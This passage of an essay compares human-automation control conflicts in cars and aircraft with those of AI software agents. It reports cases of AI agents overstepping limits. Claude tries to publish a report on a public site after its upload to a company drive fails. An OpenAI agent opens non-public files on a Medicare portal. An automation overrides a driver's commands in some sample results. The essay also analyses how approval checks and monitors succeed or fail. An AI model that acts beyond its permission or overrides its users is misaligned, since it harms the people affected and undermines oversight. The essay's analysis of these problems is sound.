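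In *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025) try to avoid guessing what a driver will do by deriving a model from a detailed computer simulation of how a driver perceives, decides and acts when following another car. A learning program repeatedly presented the simulated driver with different gaps to the car in front, recorded the responses and condensed them into a model with 13 states and 52 transitions.

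Another program then treated driving as a game between the automation and everything it could not control, including the driver. The automation could accept the driver's choice of acceleration, give a hint, or override the driver and brake. The program searched for a strategy that would keep the car from hitting the one ahead for any driver action the model allowed, and it found one. If it had found none, the designers would have had to improve the driver model or let the automation do more.

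This method can show whether the automation has enough authority to prevent a collision, a question that neither the Petri net nor Rushby's comparison addresses. But the guarantee covers only the 13-state driver. The study involved no human drivers, and Hajnorouzi and colleagues had not yet applied the step that corrects the model when the full simulation behaves differently. The model also does not represent what the driver believes about who is in control, so it would not reveal mode confusion.

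When there is no danger, the automation should leave the driver's choice unchanged. But in two no-danger rows of the published sample of results, the car accelerates although the driver has chosen to brake or hold the speed. A one-step delay in the simulation might explain this. Otherwise, the automation was overriding the driver's commands.

### Conflicts that the model leaves out

Pizziol and colleagues say their method produces no false positives, because every conflict it finds could remain unsolved, but they do not guarantee that it finds every conflict. A program can search only the states and events included in the model. A Petri net of the autopilot on Eastern 401 would not reveal the danger if it left out a light push on the control column.

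The claim about false positives also depends on which notices designers expect pilots to miss. The net represented the autopilot disconnection as hidden, but all ten pilots noticed its effects. Designers will get a long list of unlikely conflicts if they assume that pilots miss every notice, and an empty list if they assume that pilots see them all.

Adding detail to a model makes the search for conflicts harder. A machine with 20 independent on-off settings has about a million possible states. If the model also includes the operator's belief about each setting, there are about a trillion. This growth is called state-space explosion, and Pelletier and Godary (2026), in *SkiNet-Sim*, give it as one reason why Petri nets have not appealed more to engineers. They also consider classical nets too simple and the advanced versions too specialised. Their tool adds data to ordinary Petri nets, and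 they tried it on a robot's industrial inspection mission.

Software can check for some of the remaining conflicts during operation. NASA's Langley Research Center has flown drones with monitors that warn of dangerous mode changes before they happen, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes how the developers proved that the monitors' code met its specification. Such a proof does not show that the specification covers every dangerous change.

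In 2005, Dehais and colleagues proposed using Petri nets in flight to predict conflicts between the crew and the autopilot. If excessive speed disconnected the autopilot, their system would start a timer and track the crew's actions. It would report a conflict if the crew had not completed the overspeed procedure when the time ran out, for instance because they had forgotten to re-engage the autopilot. It would also report a conflict if they re-engaged the autopilot above their target altitude, because the aircraft would then continue to climb.

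Researchers could measure how much a design check misses by applying it to an aircraft already in service. Analysts who had seen no incident reports would list the conflicts they found in its design, and a second group would compare the list with the surprises crews had reported. The second group would also have to search flight recordings, because crews can't report a mode change they never noticed. If the recordings also showed how often each listed conflict arose and how far the aircraft strayed, designers would know which to fix first.

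## How these conflicts appear when AI agents work through software

Software companies use the word "agent" more narrowly than engineers do. They mean a program, built on a language model such as the one behind ChatGPT, that can browse websites, edit files, run code and send messages for a person. The person and the agent may both need to control the same resource, such as a browser window, a file or a login, even though there is nothing to steer.

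*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) connects these programs with the older research. An AI agent has to decide when to act, ask, wait, interrupt, refuse or transfer control, and allow for slow replies and actions already under way. Researchers on adjustable autonomy have long studied these decisions, for instance in the office assistants that Scerri and colleagues built. But Mirsky and colleagues warn that guarantees proved for a formal model may fail when a program misreads an instruction, lacks information or uses a tool with unexpected effects.

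### The user changes something and the agent carries on

People often take over from an AI agent for a few steps. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people who each did 20 web tasks with an agent in their browser. On ten standard tasks, people carried out an average of 1.6 of the 8.7 steps. On tasks they chose themselves, they carried out 0.9 of 7.0. The paper also gives a total of 1,476 human steps, about three times what these averages imply. They stepped in to correct mistakes, to add preferences they had not mentioned, and to operate parts of a page that the agent could not handle. Some stepped in late and finished the task themselves, while others made a short correction and returned control.

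The risky part of a user takeover is returning control to the agent. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent paused at a login page and asked the user to take over the browser (OpenAI, *ChatGPT agent*). It took no screenshots while the user was in control, which protected passwords but left it with no record of what they had done. According to Spur, a software vendor, OpenAI has since replaced it with ChatGPT Work, launched in July 2026. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a system in which users can pause the agent at any point, change its next steps or act in the browser themselves, and then let it resume.

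Suppose a user asks an agent to book a hotel room for two nights, then takes over to log in and changes the booking to three. If the agent's plan still says two nights, it may change the booking back. The problem was reversed when the drone resumed the wrong phase, because the team flying it had an outdated understanding of the situation.

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six language models adapt to a new instruction. Each model received 165 web tasks, with the new instruction sent about 60% of the way through each task. When the instruction added a requirement, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, completed 91 tasks, compared with 22 when it never received the addition. Mistral Large 3 completed 36 with the addition. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The results also don't show how many tasks the models would have completed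 with the full request from the start, so the interruption may not explain most of the failures.

Only the request changed in that test. For *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), researchers changed the environment in which the task took place. The changes made people take 8% to 23% longer, but affected AI agents much more.

A common safeguard for shared files is a version check. Suppose an agent reads version 7 of a document and plans an edit. If the user saves version 8 before the agent submits its edit, the system rejects the edit, and the agent has to read the document again. The check catches changes to the file the agent is editing, but may miss a change to another file that its plan depends on. Rereading the document also doesn't show what the user wants the agent to do next. She may expect it to adopt her edit, continue independently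 or leave that part of the work to her. *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (2026) explores these three expectations.

Cancelled work can also continue to have effects. In *Serving a Revisable World*, Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026) aborted requests to a language-model server in 18 trials, and the server still delivered a total of 170 tokens, or short pieces of text, from the cancelled work. Under their remedy, the server immediately revokes the cancelled work's authority to publish output but may let it keep its memory briefly. The server then saves whatever the new plan can reuse. This reverses the rule of release on acceptance, under which a car's automation would keep steering until the driver does. The reversal makes sense because a short gap in a program's output, unlike a gap in steering, is usually harmless.

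### The agent asks and nobody answers

AI agents often ask for help. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed the use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. When it stopped by itself, it did so to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and to seek approval in 11%.

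Products differ in what they do when the user doesn't answer. ChatGPT's cloud browser, which works on public websites from a remote computer, pauses when it needs information or a confirmation. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* mentions no time limit for this pause. The older ChatGPT agent could in some cases go ahead without the user feedback it had requested, according to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*.

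A long pause is more reasonable for a software agent than for a drone with a draining battery. In the waiting calculation, the best deadline depended heavily on how much harm waiting caused, and leaving a half-written report overnight does almost none. The agent can also work on parts of the task that don't depend on the answer. But if it has to buy tickets before a sale ends at noon, waiting until the afternoon has the same result as refusing. The agent could avoid this problem by asking at the start what to do if the user doesn't reply.

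The user may also believe she has already answered. OpenAI lists a known iOS fault in which a task may appear paused after the user approves an action, and advises reopening the conversation if nothing happens. If the task really is stuck and she has put her phone away, she and the agent are each waiting for the other.

### How well people supervise

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users to approve each action. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude Code starts work to when it stops. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users monitor the agent and step in when necessary. That may be right, but the figures count only interruptions, so users could still have missed most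 of the mistakes.

Anthropic's later data on approvals are less encouraging. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of whole plans. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session in which one request showed a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic then gave the same commands to an automatic check.

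| | Testers | Automatic check |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands stopped | 143 (13.6%) | 937 (89%) |
| Commands that only this reviewer stopped | 6 | 800 |
| Effect of a longer session | Fell from about 17% to about 5% after 50 or more requests | None |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the automatic check would have stopped only six more commands than the check alone. But Anthropic sells the product, and the testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own code. The published results also omit how often the check would have blocked a safe command. At Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, the check blocks something in about 10% of sessions. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the check is useful, but needless blocks would also raise that figure.

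Since 14 August, new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans have used the automatic check by default. It allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. When an action is blocked, Claude Code looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval of each action. The user then has to judge the cases that the machine handled worst, possibly after hours without being asked anything. A driver who has to take over at the automation's limit is in a similar position, but the user can take as long as she likes to read the request.

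Approval requests are often hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had set actions to be approved automatically. In 31, the request did not show what the action would do. For example, a request to run a short script looks routine, but approving it allows everything inside the script.

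Mistakes that produce no visible failure are especially hard to notice. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 36 people and a coding agent that sometimes delivered correct code, sometimes code that failed visibly, and sometimes code with a defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects and remained confident, even though many had run general checks. The finding about silent failures in cars therefore seems to apply to software too, even when people have time to think.

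A better display can help people find an agent's errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) compares three displays of an agent's work. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's steps and the most with a display based on a specification of the task. In a later test with 12 people, a new interface helped them find errors faster. The sample was small, but the result suggests that comparing what an agent did with what it was supposed to do may be more useful than a complete record of its work.

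### Access ends before the task does

An agent may lose the ability to finish a task that the user still wants done, because a website logs it out or a temporary permission expires. In 12% of the cases where Claude Code stopped on its own, it was requesting missing credentials or access. That figure includes access it never had, so it doesn't show how often it lost access during a task.

ChatGPT's cloud browser avoids part of the problem because it doesn't accept passwords or make payments. If a site requires either, the task stops, and ChatGPT can return the page to the user. The older ChatGPT agent instead asked the user to take over. OpenAI says these limits apply at launch, so it may relax them later.

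An agent that stops partway through a task may not know whether its last action took effect. Suppose it submits an order and the session expires before the confirmation page loads. The agent can't tell whether the shop received the order, just as the generals in the two generals problem can't tell whether their messenger got through. If it logs in and submits the order again, the user might pay twice, so it should first check her account for the order. OpenAI gives users similar advice about the cloud browser, whose final screenshot may be blank even when the task has succeeded.

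An agent that loses access to one resource may also switch to another that the user never offered. At Anthropic, Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to a company drive failed. The automatic check blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do. Claude still had the goal of sharing the report, but its permission to use the company drive did not cover other sites. A fallback needs its own permission, just as a robot allowed to steer needs separate permission to brake.

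### The user has left

OpenAI says cloud browser tasks can continue after the user leaves the conversation, though they pause for questions and stop at a login. But on some sensitive sites, the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser pauses to make sure that the user is watching, according to the company's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*.

Most unattended runs are short. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds in early 2026, but the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes, nearly twice as long as three months earlier. By August, Anthropic was recommending its newer models for tasks that run for hours. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed someone who watched YouTube while a coding agent worked.

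Developers could make an agent's permission to act expire unless the user renews it. If permission lasts an hour and the user forgets the agent at a random moment, the agent runs for another 30 minutes on average. But a three-hour task would then need two renewals, and a user who missed one would come back to half-finished work. Users might also renew out of habit, as train drivers may press a vigilance button.

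### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending opened public and non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct who knew about it and when.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Who knew |
|---|---|
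| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent opens the files. Government systems do not detect it. |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after reviewing old runs. |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public mailbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived. |
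| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability. |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident. |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the case public in New York on 23 September and criticised OpenAI's delay. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that an investigation would also examine why the government had not detected the access. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records.

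Almost eight weeks passed before OpenAI recorded the incident, and another four before it told the agency. A stop button could not have helped during that time, because the run had probably ended long before anyone looked at it. There was a similar but shorter delay in reading the email, because OpenAI had sent it to a mailbox that staff checked once a day. An alert during the run to someone responsible for responding would have been more useful than a search through what OpenAI described as billions of runs.

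### Why an AI agent has no single safe stop

The safest way to stop an AI agent depends on the step it has reached, whereas a car can often stop at the roadside and a drone can circle for a while. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) lists three options: aborting at once, finishing the current step and undoing what the agent has done. Suppose an agent is rebooking a trip and has cancelled the old flight but not bought the new one. Aborting leaves the user without a flight, and finishing may leave her with a ticket she no longer wants. The agent may also be unable to undo the cancellation because someone else has taken the seat. It would be better for the agent to buy the new ticket before cancelling the old one, or to hold both seats until she confirms.

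Some actions, such as sending an email to a customer, cannot be undone. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions it sampled from its business customers' agents were irreversible, though this relies on Claude's own classifications. If each action independently had that chance of being irreversible, an agent that took 100 actions would have a 55% chance of taking at least one irreversible action, but such actions probably cluster in certain tasks. The low share suggests that people could review irreversible actions without approving everything else. OpenAI designed its cloud browser to ask for confirmation before actions that are hard to undo or that create a financial or legal commitment.

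### Many agents and one person

*Magentic-UI* recommends that people run many agents at once, since even agents less capable than a person can make partial progress. Each agent may need an answer while the user is busy with another. If ten agents each ask a question every five minutes, and the user needs one minute to understand and answer each question, she has ten minutes of work every five minutes. The questions pile up as they did for Waymo's remote assistants, but she also has to remember ten different tasks.

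Agents can also delegate work to other agents, which may continue after a user tells the first agent to stop. Mirsky and colleagues point out that connecting agents does not establish who is responsible for a subtask or how the plan should change if one agent cannot do its part. They recommend keeping a record of responsibilities and unfinished commitments alongside the state of the work.

With such a record, a stop command could reach every agent working on the cancelled plan. The server that Zhang, Sharma and colleagues designed does something similar. It groups all of a plan's requests and revokes their authority together. It can stop text still waiting for delivery, but it can't recall an email that an agent has already sent.
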